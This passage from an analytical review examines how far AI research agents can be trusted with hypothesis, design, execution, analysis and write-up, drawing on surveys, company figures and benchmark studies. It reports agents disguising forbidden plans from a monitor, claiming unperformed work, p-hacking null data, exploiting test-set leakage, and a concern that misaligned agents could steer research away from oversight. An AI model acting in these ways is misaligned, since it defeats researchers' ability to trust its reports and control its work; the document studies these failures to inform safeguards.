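The totals are more informative than the separate columns because a system's level in every row is the highest level it reaches at any stage. Analysis is the most commonly automated stage, handled by 18 of the 24 systems (75%), followed by running experiments, handled by 17. Only 10 systems (42%) come up with research ideas, and 11 (46%) write papers. Differences of one or two systems mean little in a sample this small.

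Hypothesis generation appears in 15 of the 24 systems, as many as coding. Ideation is less common, although it also belongs to the hypothesis stage, probably because many systems start from a topic that a person supplies and then form hypotheses about it. In 21 of the systems, there is at least one point where a person contributes something, such as a topic, a code template or an approval.

The L3 ratings for the two systems in the last row are odd, since feeding results back into the next step is supposed to define L4. Ding and colleagues may have judged the feedback in these systems too limited to qualify, as they did with ChatBattery. Choosing between L3 and L4 evidently takes some judgement.

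These counts cover what developers have built and don't measure use, so a prototype that ran once counts as much as a program with thousands of users. The survey concentrates on computational research. It includes five systems from chemistry, materials science and similar fields mainly for contrast, so the totals would probably look different for biology or medicine.

### How much researchers delegate

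Evidence of how researchers use AI research agents comes from Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025 that required every paper to have an AI system as its main author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports how human co-authors described the division of work in 253 complete submissions. They rated each of four parts of the project (hypothesis, design and implementation, analysis, and writing) as at least 95% human, mostly human, mostly AI, or at least 95% AI.

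| Reported division of work | Submissions | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% AI in all four parts | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| More than half AI in all four parts | 56.7% | 55.3% |

People had more input into hypotheses and experimental design, and gave AI more freedom in analysis and writing. One reason may be the models' perceived lack of creativity, which several co-authors complained about. One wrote that a model struggled to go beyond the templates it was given. However, the organisers asked about design and implementation in one question, so the answers cannot show whether people designed the experiments and left the coding to AI.

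Bianchi and colleagues take the lower share of almost fully automated projects among accepted papers as a sign that better work involved more human input. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. About seven of the 48 accepted papers (14.9%) were almost fully automated, compared with about 11 expected if acceptance had nothing to do with automation. By a standard statistical test, a gap this large would arise by chance more than one time in ten. The share of papers with mostly AI work in all four parts hardly differs between submissions and accepted papers.

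Acceptance was also an imperfect measure of quality. Three language models scored every submission, and only the 79 papers with the best average scores went to a human expert. On a scale from 1 to 6, one model's scores averaged 2.30 and another's 4.23. The models' scores were only moderately correlated (0.48 on average). Some projects with very little human input may have been rejected because of these reviewers' biases.

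The conference also attracted an unusual group. Its rules required AI to lead the work, so researchers who use AI only to tidy their English had no reason to take part. We therefore can't infer much about research in general from the finding that over half of the projects were mostly AI throughout. Comparing the parts of a project is more useful, because the same people rated all four.

Ratings from one large project show a similar order. In September 2026, nine core contributors to *ZGCM-1*, a language model that a Chinese team trained from scratch, rated how autonomously AI agents had handled 11 kinds of task. The mean ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were 4.0 for experimentation and monitoring, 3.6 for evaluation, 2.0 for learning algorithms and 1.9 for the model's basic structure, or architecture. People largely decided what kind of model to build, and agents mostly ran and monitored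 the experiments.

The difference between learning algorithms and architecture is about as large as if one of the nine raters had scored them one point apart and the rest had scored them equally. The gap between 4.0 and 1.9 is much more robust, averaging more than two points per rater. But the nine were rating their own project, and their paper presents its use of AI agents as one of its achievements. They may have overstated the agents' autonomy, although this would not obviously explain why they rated some tasks so much lower than others.

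The conference and the ZGCM-1 team thus agree that people keep more of the hypothesis and design stages than of execution or analysis. This seems to conflict with Ding and colleagues' counts, in which 15 of 24 systems generate hypotheses and 15 design experiments. Developers have built agents that can propose a hypothesis, but many researchers who use them still prefer to choose the hypothesis themselves, which may explain the apparent conflict.

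The difference is reversed for write-up. Fewer than half of the surveyed systems write papers, yet the Agents4Science co-authors left much of the writing to AI. Most used general-purpose models such as GPT, Gemini or Claude, and only 16.7% of accepted papers involved a specialised research agent. Researchers can ask an ordinary chatbot to draft a paper, so counting specialised systems probably underestimates how much of the writing they delegate.

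### Company figures

AI companies use research agents to help build their next models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but that no system can yet design and develop its own successor fully autonomously.

Anthropic has published figures on the Epoch AI scale, which Pistillo and colleagues cite from a report by Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of the Anthropic Institute. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at "AI collaborates" or above, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured. By subtraction, at least about 64% of the work was at "AI collaborates" and less than 10% was below it.

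| Epoch AI level | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|
| 5: AI is autonomous | None |
| 4: AI leads, and people supervise and approve outputs | 26% |
| 3: AI does large chunks, and people make the calls | More than 64% |
| 0 to 2: AI assists at most | Less than 10% |

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is remarkable. The figure of over 90% mostly covers work in which people still directed the AI closely and put the pieces together. Similarly, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase as of November 2026, but that share doesn't measure whether a person specified each change in detail or barely looked at it.

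Pistillo and colleagues infer from the 26% that companies are increasingly handing over important decisions, such as whether a model is safe to release. The scale alone does not support that inference, because at level 4 a person still sets the overall task and approves the output, and the task could be as modest as making a program run faster. They also acknowledge that decision-making is the least automated part of the work and that people still make the major choices about whether to proceed. An Anthropic project is better evidence for their concern, because agents designed every experiment and people contributed little except the direction.

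Pistillo and colleagues are right, however, that an average can conceal a fully automated project. Suppose a company has four research projects with 25 equal tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. It might lead six or seven tasks in each project, with people still involved in all four. Or it might lead all 25 tasks in one project and a single task in another. The company would report 26% in both cases, but in the second, AI would be leading an entire project. A breakdown by project would reveal this, which is one reason they want more detailed reporting.

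The share also depends on how a company counts tasks, so two companies with identical practices could report different shares. A long coding job counts for more than a quick decision about which model to train if the company weights tasks by the hours people once spent on them, but the two count equally if every task has the same weight.

OpenAI's main figure compares the amount of work done by agents and humans. As of November 2026, its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour, according to Pistillo and colleagues, so agents supplied about 85% of all workdays. OpenAI has also reported how often its agents succeed at various tasks, using Epoch AI's list, but not their levels of automation, so its figures can't be used to check Anthropic's 26%.

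A ratio of workdays shows how much agents work, but not who makes the decisions. The ratio for one scientist with 40 agents is the same whether the scientist approves every training run or none. A single large project can also distort the ratio. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or 110,000 eight-hour workdays.

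An assessment of Anthropic is consistent with the large share of work at "AI collaborates". METR, an independent evaluator, studied the company between August and October 2026 using internal data and staff interviews. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to AI, mainly through AI helping researchers rather than working autonomously. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the published assessment left out most of the decisive evidence, so outside readers can check only part of these findings.

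### What self-ratings can and cannot show

Apart from METR's assessment, most of this evidence on use comes from people who rated their own work. They know things an outsider could easily miss, such as a decision they made over lunch. They can also compare the parts of a project they worked on. If a contributor to ZGCM-1 remembers spending weeks on the architecture while agents monitored the training runs, that is useful evidence that people delegated monitoring more than architecture, even if the exact ratings are unreliable.

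Percentages are harder to interpret because people can measure a contribution in several ways. Suppose the sycophancy agents work for 40 hours and the scientist for two. Measured by time, AI did 95% of the work, which would put the project in the highest band at Agents4Science. But in those two hours, the scientist might have chosen the question, replaced a bad metric and rejected the main conclusion. A co-author who measures contribution by decisions could honestly describe the project as mostly human.

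Incentives can bias the answers in either direction. The Agents4Science co-authors had a reason to emphasise AI's part, since the conference required AI to make substantial contributions. Researchers submitting to journals that prohibit AI authors have a reason to play it down, and Bianchi and colleagues say these researchers often hide their use of AI. A company may want to impress investors with a high level of automation, but a high figure could attract regulators, so it is hard to tell which way company figures are biased.

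Self-ratings are especially poor evidence of meaningful human control. For example, many participants in Anthropic's trial with a covertly biased agent would probably have said they made the decision themselves. Similarly, a supervisor who approves a flawed analysis because the summary reads well will remember checking it. That supervisor would get the same rating, on every scale that counts approvals, as one who had examined the raw results.

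Records of the work itself avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Researchers report a similar division in their own projects. Claude did more work per instruction for people with more expertise in the subject.

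Such records have limits too. The sessions were about coding, which is only part of the execution stage, and Anthropic analysed the use of its own product. A transcript also leaves out any work done before someone opens the program. If a scientist spends a month deciding which question to study and then types one instruction, the transcript contains only the instruction.

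## How much of hypothesis and design can be delegated?

A research group can leave a decision to agents if some check will catch a bad choice before it does much harm. *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation*, a 2026 ICML paper, turns this idea into a principle called verifier-matched autonomy. A system's autonomy is hard to interpret without knowing the strength, cost and speed of the verifier of its claims.

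These properties often conflict. In the sycophancy project, a short script can confirm within seconds that a run used the approved data, but that provides no evidence about sycophancy. Asking 200 people to talk to the trained models would provide much better evidence, but it might take two weeks. By then, the agents could have finished all 40 runs and drafted the paper. The ICML paper calls this kind of risk "closure failure", where a paper looks settled before anyone has adequately checked its claims.

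The principle is about how to describe a system, but it also suggests how to choose a level. If the verifier is strong, fast and cheap to run, agents can act first and report afterwards (level 7), because it will soon catch mistakes. If the verifier is weak, a person has to choose or approve the action beforehand. If it is strong but slow, agents can take reversible actions immediately and wait for the result before taking irreversible ones. This test applies to all five stages.

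### How strong are the available verifiers?

Ding and colleagues rank verifiers in eight tiers. They ask whether passing the check guarantees that a claim is true, and how hard it is for an agent to pass without being right.

| Tier | Verifier | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal proof checker | A program confirms every step of a mathematical proof |
| 2 | Executable test | Code gives the right output for inputs with known answers |
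| 3 | Physical measurement or simulator | An instrument measures a new material |
| 4 | Comparison with a source | The cited paper supports the sentence that cites it |
| 5 | Proxy score | A trained model does better on a benchmark |
| 6 | Expert judgement | An experienced researcher finds the plan convincing |
| 7 | Weak signals from other agents or logs | The agents in a team agree with one another |
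| 8 | The model's own judgement | A model approves its own output |

The order is only a rough guide. Expert judgement ranks below a proxy score because a persuasive agent can mislead a person, but scores can be misleading too. A model that contradicts everyone gets a perfect score on the sycophancy metric, but an experienced researcher would notice the problem after talking to it for a few minutes. The ranking also leaves out cost and delay, so a group can't choose a level from the table alone.

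Ding and colleagues find that checks are weak for ideas, stronger for coding and execution, and weak again for review, where one language model often judges another. When an agent proposes a hypothesis, nobody can yet check whether it is true, so reviewers judge whether it seems new and plausible.

Even a perfect verifier can't establish whether a question was worth asking. This is clearest in mathematics. Ding and colleagues describe TxGraffiti, a program that proposes inequalities, which a computer can test by searching a table of known objects for counterexamples. People still have to decide which of the surviving conjectures are interesting, and machine judgements of interest differ from human ones. Similarly, Zimmer and colleagues mention Aletheia, an AI system that solved several open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Its proofs can be checked for correctness, but the judgement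 that the problems were worth solving came from Erdős.

This objection limits verifier-matched autonomy but does not refute it. If expert judgement is the best verifier of a question's importance, the principle itself implies a low level of automation for choosing the question.

### Generating ideas

Generating ideas is easier to delegate than choosing among them, because a bad idea on a list does little harm. The best-known comparison of human and AI ideas is a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, which Ding and colleagues summarise. Expert researchers in natural language processing and an AI agent both wrote research ideas, and reviewers who did not know the source of each idea rated the agent's as more novel. But the agent often repeated itself, and language models' ratings of the ideas correlated poorly with the reviewers'.

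In a 2025 follow-up, Si and colleagues had both kinds of ideas carried out. Ideas rated highly novel on paper did not do well when tested, so novelty ratings were a poor predictor of results.

Those studies tested models that are now old. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tested six newer ones, which wrote over 90,000 proposals in four research areas using only literature available in 2025. The benchmark compares the proposals with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The proposals covered much the same tasks and methods as the published work, but rarely the same concrete approaches.

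A model could score badly on this test by having a good idea that no one else had. The benchmark therefore also included a blind comparison, in which experts judged proposals against the 2026 papers without knowing the origin of either. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Proposals that matched no human paper did worst, so they were probably weak ideas rather than good ones that people had missed. The comparison still favours people somewhat, because a published paper usually describes an idea that worked.

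A long list can also contain less variety than it seems. Ding and colleagues point out that novelty scores compare each idea with earlier papers, not with the agent's other ideas. A thousand "novel" proposals may therefore be variations on a few templates. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When two extra agents had to satisfy a novelty judge, the winning sycophancy method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas, but the new winner did worse than the usual method in a broader audit of the model's behaviour. A shortlist should include ideas that work in different ways, but novelty alone is not a reason to pick one.

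### Choosing without a test

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

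The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so most of the models' scores can't be distinguished from chance, and even the best model probably did worse than the other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

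People are not very reliable at this task either. The researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time before discussion. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for strongly confident preferences, and it reached 77% only when Baig and colleagues kept just the pairs with a wide gap in scores. A scientist choosing alone between two similar proposals may therefore have little advantage over a model.

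Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with researchers, who may all be wrong. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, an online forum, doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

### Testing ideas instead of choosing

In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents' methods beat the ideas of 28 researchers, which suggests that more of this work may be delegable. The researchers averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents passed the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150.

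Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from a researcher's idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Human ideas may still have helped both groups, because all the agents began with a survey of published research. In a separate test on sycophancy, the improvement was 29% of the maximum possible with the survey and 21% without it, but the test compared only one run of each kind.

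The results are compatible with *TASTE* because the agents had a different task. A model taking *TASTE* has to recognise the better proposal by reading it, whereas the agents could test a method by training a model for half an hour and looking at the score. They could try roughly 150 methods, so they didn't have to choose well.

Suppose the sycophancy group has two hypotheses, and agents pick the better one 60% of the time. If testing each hypothesis takes a half-hour run, the agents can test both. If each needs the three-day run, and the group can do only one, the agents will test the worse hypothesis 40% of the time. An experienced researcher would do so 23% of the time, if the *TASTE* figures also held for real success.

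Trying everything works only with a trustworthy score. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) recommends delegating "number-go-up tasks", which have an easily checked numerical result, and leaving people to decide which numbers are worth raising and why. Chen and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their agents have nothing to optimise when a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

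Developers are trying to build better verifiers for hypotheses. Some benchmarks hide a published discovery and test whether an agent can find it again. Ding and colleagues report that the best agents pass only about 20% of one such benchmark, ResearchClawBench. A system called Popper designs and runs statistical tests that could refute a hypothesis. But these methods need either a known discovery or a test that someone can run now, and the most original hypotheses often have neither.

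### Metric, comparison and stopping rule

Agents do better at design once someone has fixed the question. *TasteVal* (2026), from P-Zero Research, gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research and compared their results with the best attempt by human experts on each. The experts used an estimated 2.3 times as much compute (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed to reach their score. At that rate, agents could learn from about 17 consecutive runs what an expert would learn from 40, though the interval allows for 9 to 35.

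Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar contrast in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. The comparison covers only one scholar in one field, and *IdeaTaste* points to a different weakness. Its models identified the directions researchers were pursuing but fell short on the concrete approaches. Both results can be right, because a model can recognise what a field is working on without picking the best question in it.

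The problems in *TasteVal* came with a score, so agents could learn from a bad design and try again. In an ordinary project, the agents may also choose the score. Ding and colleagues find that research agents usually check that an experiment ran and a number changed, but rarely that the comparison was fair. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,099 real proposals to test whether models can recognise unsound methods before anyone runs the experiment. They worry that agents without this check will repeat flawed methods on a large scale.

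The first design decision is the metric. Chen and colleagues found that optimising a single benchmark did not produce improvements that carried over to other tests, so they combined three to five. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (maximum score − original score)

They then took the geometric mean, which for two benchmarks is the square root of the product. Suppose the sycophancy group adds questions on which the user is right. A model that contradicts everyone scores 1.0 on the old questions and 0 on the new ones. Its ordinary average is 0.5, which beats a more sensible model that scores 0.4 on both. With the geometric mean, the first model scores 0 and the second scores 0.4.

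The group can test a metric before using it by writing three tiny programs that imitate models: one that always gives in to the user, one that always contradicts the user, and one that is always right. If the metric doesn't rank the third above the other two, it needs fixing. The original sycophancy metric would fail because it gives the second and third programs the same perfect score. This test takes minutes and moves part of the decision from expert judgement to tier 2, but it catches only the flaws that somebody thought to imitate.

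The baseline needs similar care. If the agents compare a model trained on polite disagreement with the same model before that training, any difference could come from the extra training rather than the disagreement. A fairer baseline is a model trained for just as long on ordinary conversations. Agents trying to show a large improvement have a reason to prefer the first baseline, and the results would look credible with either one.

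The stopping rule determines when the agents may stop collecting results. Suppose the training has no effect, and the agents analyse all the data so far after each of four rounds of ten runs. If they stop as soon as the result is significant at the 5% level, their chance of a false positive is about 13%. It stays at 5% if they analyse the data only once, at the end. They can also analyse the data early and keep the chance at 5% if they set a strict enough threshold in advance.

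### One approval for many runs

In the workflow of Zimmer and colleagues, a researcher supplies the question, the evaluation criteria and any earlier work. Fixing these before the first run lets a single approval cover many later steps. The agent asks about anything unclear and writes a plan. Once the researcher approves it, the agent can work for hours or days without asking again. The longest session lasted over 20 hours.

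At five minutes each, approving 40 launches separately would take the scientist 200 minutes. Spending an hour reviewing the plan instead would save 140 minutes and let the scientist consider the runs together, which is the only way to notice that none of them repeats an earlier one. The launches can then run at level 7, although the design they follow was at level 5.

However, the approval must be binding. Chen and colleagues tied each approval to the exact code, so any edit required a new approval, and the evaluator scored only approved methods. A second monitor compared the code with the written description and rejected methods whose description was wrong or left out something important. The sycophancy group could use ordinary software to block any run whose metric, baseline or number of test questions differs from the plan.

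A binding plan can still be bad. If the scientist approves the original sycophancy metric, the software will apply it to all 40 runs. The scientist may also accept the agents' view of the problem too readily because the agents wrote the plan. And agents may try to mislead the reviewer. Of the 39 methods that Chen and colleagues excluded for cheating, eight involved attempts to disguise a forbidden plan. The reviewer was an AI monitor, and none of the eight reached the top three. But a human reviewer with 20 plans to read could also be fooled.

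A plan also can't cover every possible result. Zimmer and colleagues warn that an agent may pursue an unproductive direction for too long, especially if the plan lacks detail. They therefore expect the researcher to read the agent's report periodically and adjust the priorities. Of the 40 runs, the scientist could approve the first ten and require a new approval to continue if no mixture has beaten the baseline by then. Some departures from a plan are visible only in the logs, so a scientist who has approved the plan still needs to check the work.

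### Who should set the direction?

Pistillo and colleagues divide decision-making into direction-setting (choosing research questions and experiments) and authorization (approving steps with severe or hard-to-reverse effects). They write that people at frontier AI companies still do most of both, but that the companies expect to fully automate AI research and development between 2027 and 2028.

Pistillo and colleagues think it is dangerous to let agents set priorities, because people may lose track of which goals the agents are pursuing, as well as how. A misaligned agent, meaning one whose goals differ from its developers', could steer research towards AI systems that are harder to monitor, or waste the safety team's budget on useless experiments. Such choices would be harder to detect than a bug because each might look like a reasonable difference of opinion. Zimmer and colleagues want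 researchers to stay in charge because they think mathematicians and other researchers should shape how their fields use AI.

However, the advantage of human choice may be shrinking. Chen and colleagues' agents did no better when they started from researchers' ideas, and the best model in *TasteVal* designed experiments more efficiently than experts. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap on *TASTE*. People also slow the work down, and Pistillo and colleagues themselves expect competition to push companies to remove the remaining human steps.

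There is good evidence that people's advantage over agents is shrinking in design on problems with a score, but little evidence that it is shrinking in the choice of question. How much people delay the research depends on how often they have to decide. Suppose a scientist takes one day to choose a hypothesis and the agents take 13 days to test it. Removing the scientist's day would make the project only 1.08 times as fast. If better agents could finish the testing in one day, removing the scientist's day would double the speed. The pressure to delegate will therefore grow as testing gets faster, even if agents become no better at choosing hypotheses.

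An agent could have excellent judgement and still use it for the wrong purpose, so the argument from danger applies even if agents choose better than people on average. It is a strong reason for people to set the direction when agents are building their own successors, but a much weaker one for a small sycophancy experiment, where a poor choice wastes some computing time. For such experiments, the main reason for people to choose is the evidence that models are still poor at choosing.

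### Levels for the two stages

These ranges are a judgement based on the available verifiers, and no one has tested them. Lower levels are always possible, but researchers get less help from the agents at those levels.

| Decision | Best verifier beforehand | Reasonable levels | In the sycophancy project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating hypotheses | Little needed, since rejecting an idea is cheap | Up to 7 | The agents list 40 changes to the training data and record why they reject any |
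| Choosing the question and main hypothesis | Expert judgement | 2 to 4 | The scientist picks from three hypotheses that work in different ways |
| Choosing which variants to try in short runs | A tested metric | 5 to 7 | The agents pick variants of the chosen hypothesis and report the scores |
| Setting the metric, baseline and stopping rule | Expert judgement and tests with imitation models | 3 to 5 | The scientist compares two metrics, then approves the whole plan |
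| Filling in details within an approved plan | Software that compares each run with the plan | 6 or 7 | The agents set the order of the runs and report it |

Level 3 is usually better than level 4 for the main hypothesis, given Sharkey's objection to single proposals. In *TASTE*, researchers agreed more after discussion, so the scientist and a colleague could score the three hypotheses separately and then discuss any disagreement. That might take an hour, which is a short time to spend before a three-day run.

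Level 5 is easier to defend for the plan than for the hypothesis because the scientist can check a plan item by item. For example, they can check whether it includes a baseline and whether its stopping rule allows for repeated looks at the data. If the scientist lacks the expertise to check these items, their approval adds little, and the group should find another reviewer before starting the runs.

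## How much of execution, analysis and write-up can be delegated?

Once the scientist has approved a plan, most of the agents' remaining work leaves something to check, such as a log, a score or a sentence with a number in it. To control that work, the scientist still needs relevant information, the ability to understand it, time to act, and the power to change the outcome. During execution, the scientist is most likely to lack the power to change the outcome, because some actions are permanent. During analysis and write-up, the scientist more often lacks information, because the agents select which results to show.

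### Cheap and reversible steps in execution

Execution has some of the strongest verifiers available, such as error messages and tests with known answers. If the sycophancy agents repair a crashed run badly, the group loses half an hour of computing. The scientist can read about the mistake the next morning and still have the run repeated, so level 7 passes all four parts of the test.

This holds only if the logs are complete and the agents have a spending limit. An agent that keeps restarting the same broken half-hour run from 6 p.m. on Friday until 9 a.m. on Monday will waste 126 runs, more than three times the number in the whole project.

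Having a person approve each piece of code may not make delegation much safer, because people often miss errors that the tests don't catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect but passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed the defect in just 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

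People who fixed the defect spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who missed it (10.8 minutes versus 5.8). A visible failure made participants more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and some tasks were much harder than others. Still, an hour spent improving tests will probably help more than an hour spent approving code that has passed weak tests. The sycophancy group could label 50 conversations by hand, including some polite refusals to change an answer, and require the scoring program to reproduce the labels.

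### Steering by the output alone

A scientist who looks only at the final output may see that something is wrong without being able to tell the agents how to fix it. In *The Observability Gap*, Wang and Wang (2026) had a coding agent build 3D scenes of a house with a few trees and cars. A human evaluator saw only the pictures, not the code, and described what was wrong. A scene succeeded only if nothing was missing, everything stood on the ground, no objects collided, and the sizes were plausible. The agent did 30 runs with instructions at three levels of detail, and none fully succeeded.

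The agent alternated between two faults. In one version, its program treated contact with the ground as a collision, so it could not find a valid place for the trees and cars, ran out of time and left them out. When the evaluator pointed out the missing objects, the agent rewrote the code without checking for collisions with the house, and objects overlapped the house. After the evaluator reported the overlap, the agent restored all the checks, and the objects disappeared again.

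Wang and Wang then added one instruction about the code, to leave the ground out of the collision checks. In three new tests, the agent reached a successful scene within three rounds. This is better evidence for the value of a correct diagnosis than for the value of access to the code, because nobody tested whether the evaluator could have found the cause by reading the program. The study also had only one evaluator and one kind of task.

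The sycophancy scientist could have the same difficulty with a surprisingly low score, which might come from the training data, the scoring program or answers that were cut off. Wang and Wang recommend reporting signals from inside the process, such as timeouts, so that people don't have to choose between reading all the code and reading none. For the sycophancy runs, the agents could report how many answers were cut off and how many the program failed to score.

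### Reversibility as a ground for approval gates

An approval gate is worth the delay when a report afterwards would come too late, as with the three-day run, a permanent deletion or a published paper. The same is true of a physical experiment, which may use up the last of a sample, damage an instrument or injure someone. Such actions belong at level 5 or lower.

When the only possible loss is money, the group can estimate whether a gate is worthwhile. Suppose the three-day run costs $2,000, there is a 5% chance that the agents have set it up wrongly, and the scientist would catch 39% of such mistakes, the rate at which Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed hidden defects. On average, a review saves

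0.05 × 0.39 × $2,000 = $39.

If the review takes five minutes of the scientist's time, worth about $8, it pays for itself. For a $20 run with the same odds, the review would save 39 cents, less than it costs. It breaks even on a run costing about $400. This calculation ignores the cost of waiting, and it doesn't work for a hazardous experiment or a false publication, where other people bear much of the loss.

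A group can also make some actions reversible and then delegate them. Software can move "deleted" files to storage that the agents cannot empty, which makes level 7 reasonable for deletions. It can also pause the three-day run after two hours until the scientist has looked at the early scores. Physical experiments are harder to make safe this way because restoring a backup cannot undo a chemical reaction, but a trial with a small quantity of material limits the damage.

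Using fewer gates also reduces approval fatigue, and it seems to be what users want. *Hedwig* (2026), a study of adjustable autonomy for coding agents, surveyed 21 experienced users. Eleven preferred to check in at key milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened. But 13 of the 21 also worried about subtle bugs that pass review, so the preference for fewer check-ins doesn't show that milestone reviews catch enough bugs.

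### Evidence that a run took place

Level 7 depends on truthful reports, but an agent may report work it never did. Ruiying Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, tested a system of agents on eight small computing tasks, such as training an image model. When the agents were told to criticise their own work but had no outside checks, they claimed to have completed all eight tasks, and no verifiable evidence supported any of the claims.

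Chen then added two software checks. Before a run, the first check rejected any plan that didn't name the run, the files it would produce and the measurements that would show success. After the run, the second check looked it up in a separate experiment log and confirmed that it had finished and that the files existed. With both checks, seven tasks passed and the first check blocked the eighth, whose plan contained a placeholder instead of evidence. The eight tasks took 26 minutes in total, compared with 24 without the checks.

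The contrast is smaller than it looks. Logging was optional in the version without checks, so an agent could have done some of the work without recording it. Chen ran each task only once per system, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model. In the version with only the second check, Chen counted two tasks as false claims even though the check had rejected both. In those cases, checking the plan first mainly avoided a wasted run.

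"Verified" here also means only that a run finished and saved its files, so a sycophancy run with a useless metric would pass both checks. The checks are a good precondition for level 7, but they don't give a person control, because the approval is automated.

### Choosing an analysis after seeing the data

Calculating a statistic that the plan already specifies is about as safe to delegate as restarting a run. The danger is that agents choose what to calculate after seeing the data. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. A valid analysis fixed in advance would have produced a statistically significant result about 5% of the time, but the agents reported one between 54% and 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 54% of cases, equivalent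 to picking the best of 15 independent tests, and GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, equivalent to picking the best of 41.

The wording of the request invited a search, so a neutral question might produce fewer false findings. The agents may not have intended to mislead anyone. Trying several reasonable analyses and reporting the clearest result is enough to invalidate a p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no real effect). Some agents corrected for the number of tests they had run, but this didn't solve the problem, because the data had also influenced which tests they tried.

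Gunsilius and colleagues propose a remedy that would be hard to apply to a human analyst. They reset the agent and run it again on many random subsamples of the data, recording when it chooses the same analysis as before. They then calculate

λ = (how often it chooses that analysis when the result looks favourable) ÷ (how often it chooses it overall).

A subsample is "favourable" if its p-value is at least as low as the original one. If λ is 1, the choice of analysis didn't depend on the result. By Bayes' rule, the corrected p-value is the original multiplied by λ. Suppose the sycophancy agents choose their analysis in 60% of favourable subsamples but only 25% of all subsamples. Then λ is 60/25 = 2.4, and a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.072, which is no longer significant.

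In simulations, this correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5%. On real data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, although it had explicitly tried to limit its own search. Claude Sonnet 5.5, on a different dataset, chose the same analysis every time. The method requires many repeated runs. It also assumes that nobody changes the instructions after seeing a result, so it can't correct for a scientist who dislikes the first answer and asks for another.

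Some people use agents to look for the result they want. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that help a company's staff compare versions of a product. Some users asked whether any seven-day period gave a significant result, or whether there was a valid reason to remove an inconvenient date. In some sessions, the agent recommended removing unfavourable days. The company now audits finished sessions for such requests. Keeping a person in the loop does not protect against selective analysis if that person wants a particular result, so the scientist, like the agent, should have to follow the analysis plan.

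### Leakage and the choice among many runs

Agents can also select among experiments. Luo and colleagues gave two research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, sets of five candidate experiments to choose from. When the candidate with the best training and validation results also had the best test results, Agent Laboratory chose it 78.5% of the time and The AI Scientist-v2 82%. When the researchers reversed the order of the test scores and left everything else unchanged, those shares fell to 43.5% and 31.5%. The AI Scientist-v2 chose the candidate with the worst training and validation results 49% of the time, because that candidate now had the best test score.

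This is a form of leakage, in which information from the final test influences earlier choices and inflates the reported result. Luo and colleagues also looked for cruder leakage by randomly flipping 20% or 30% of the labels in a dataset. No method should then score much above 80% or 70%, but three runs of The AI Scientist-v2 reported 100%. Both systems had sometimes used part of the dataset or invented a new one, and they did not always disclose this in the finished papers. Neither had trained on the test data.

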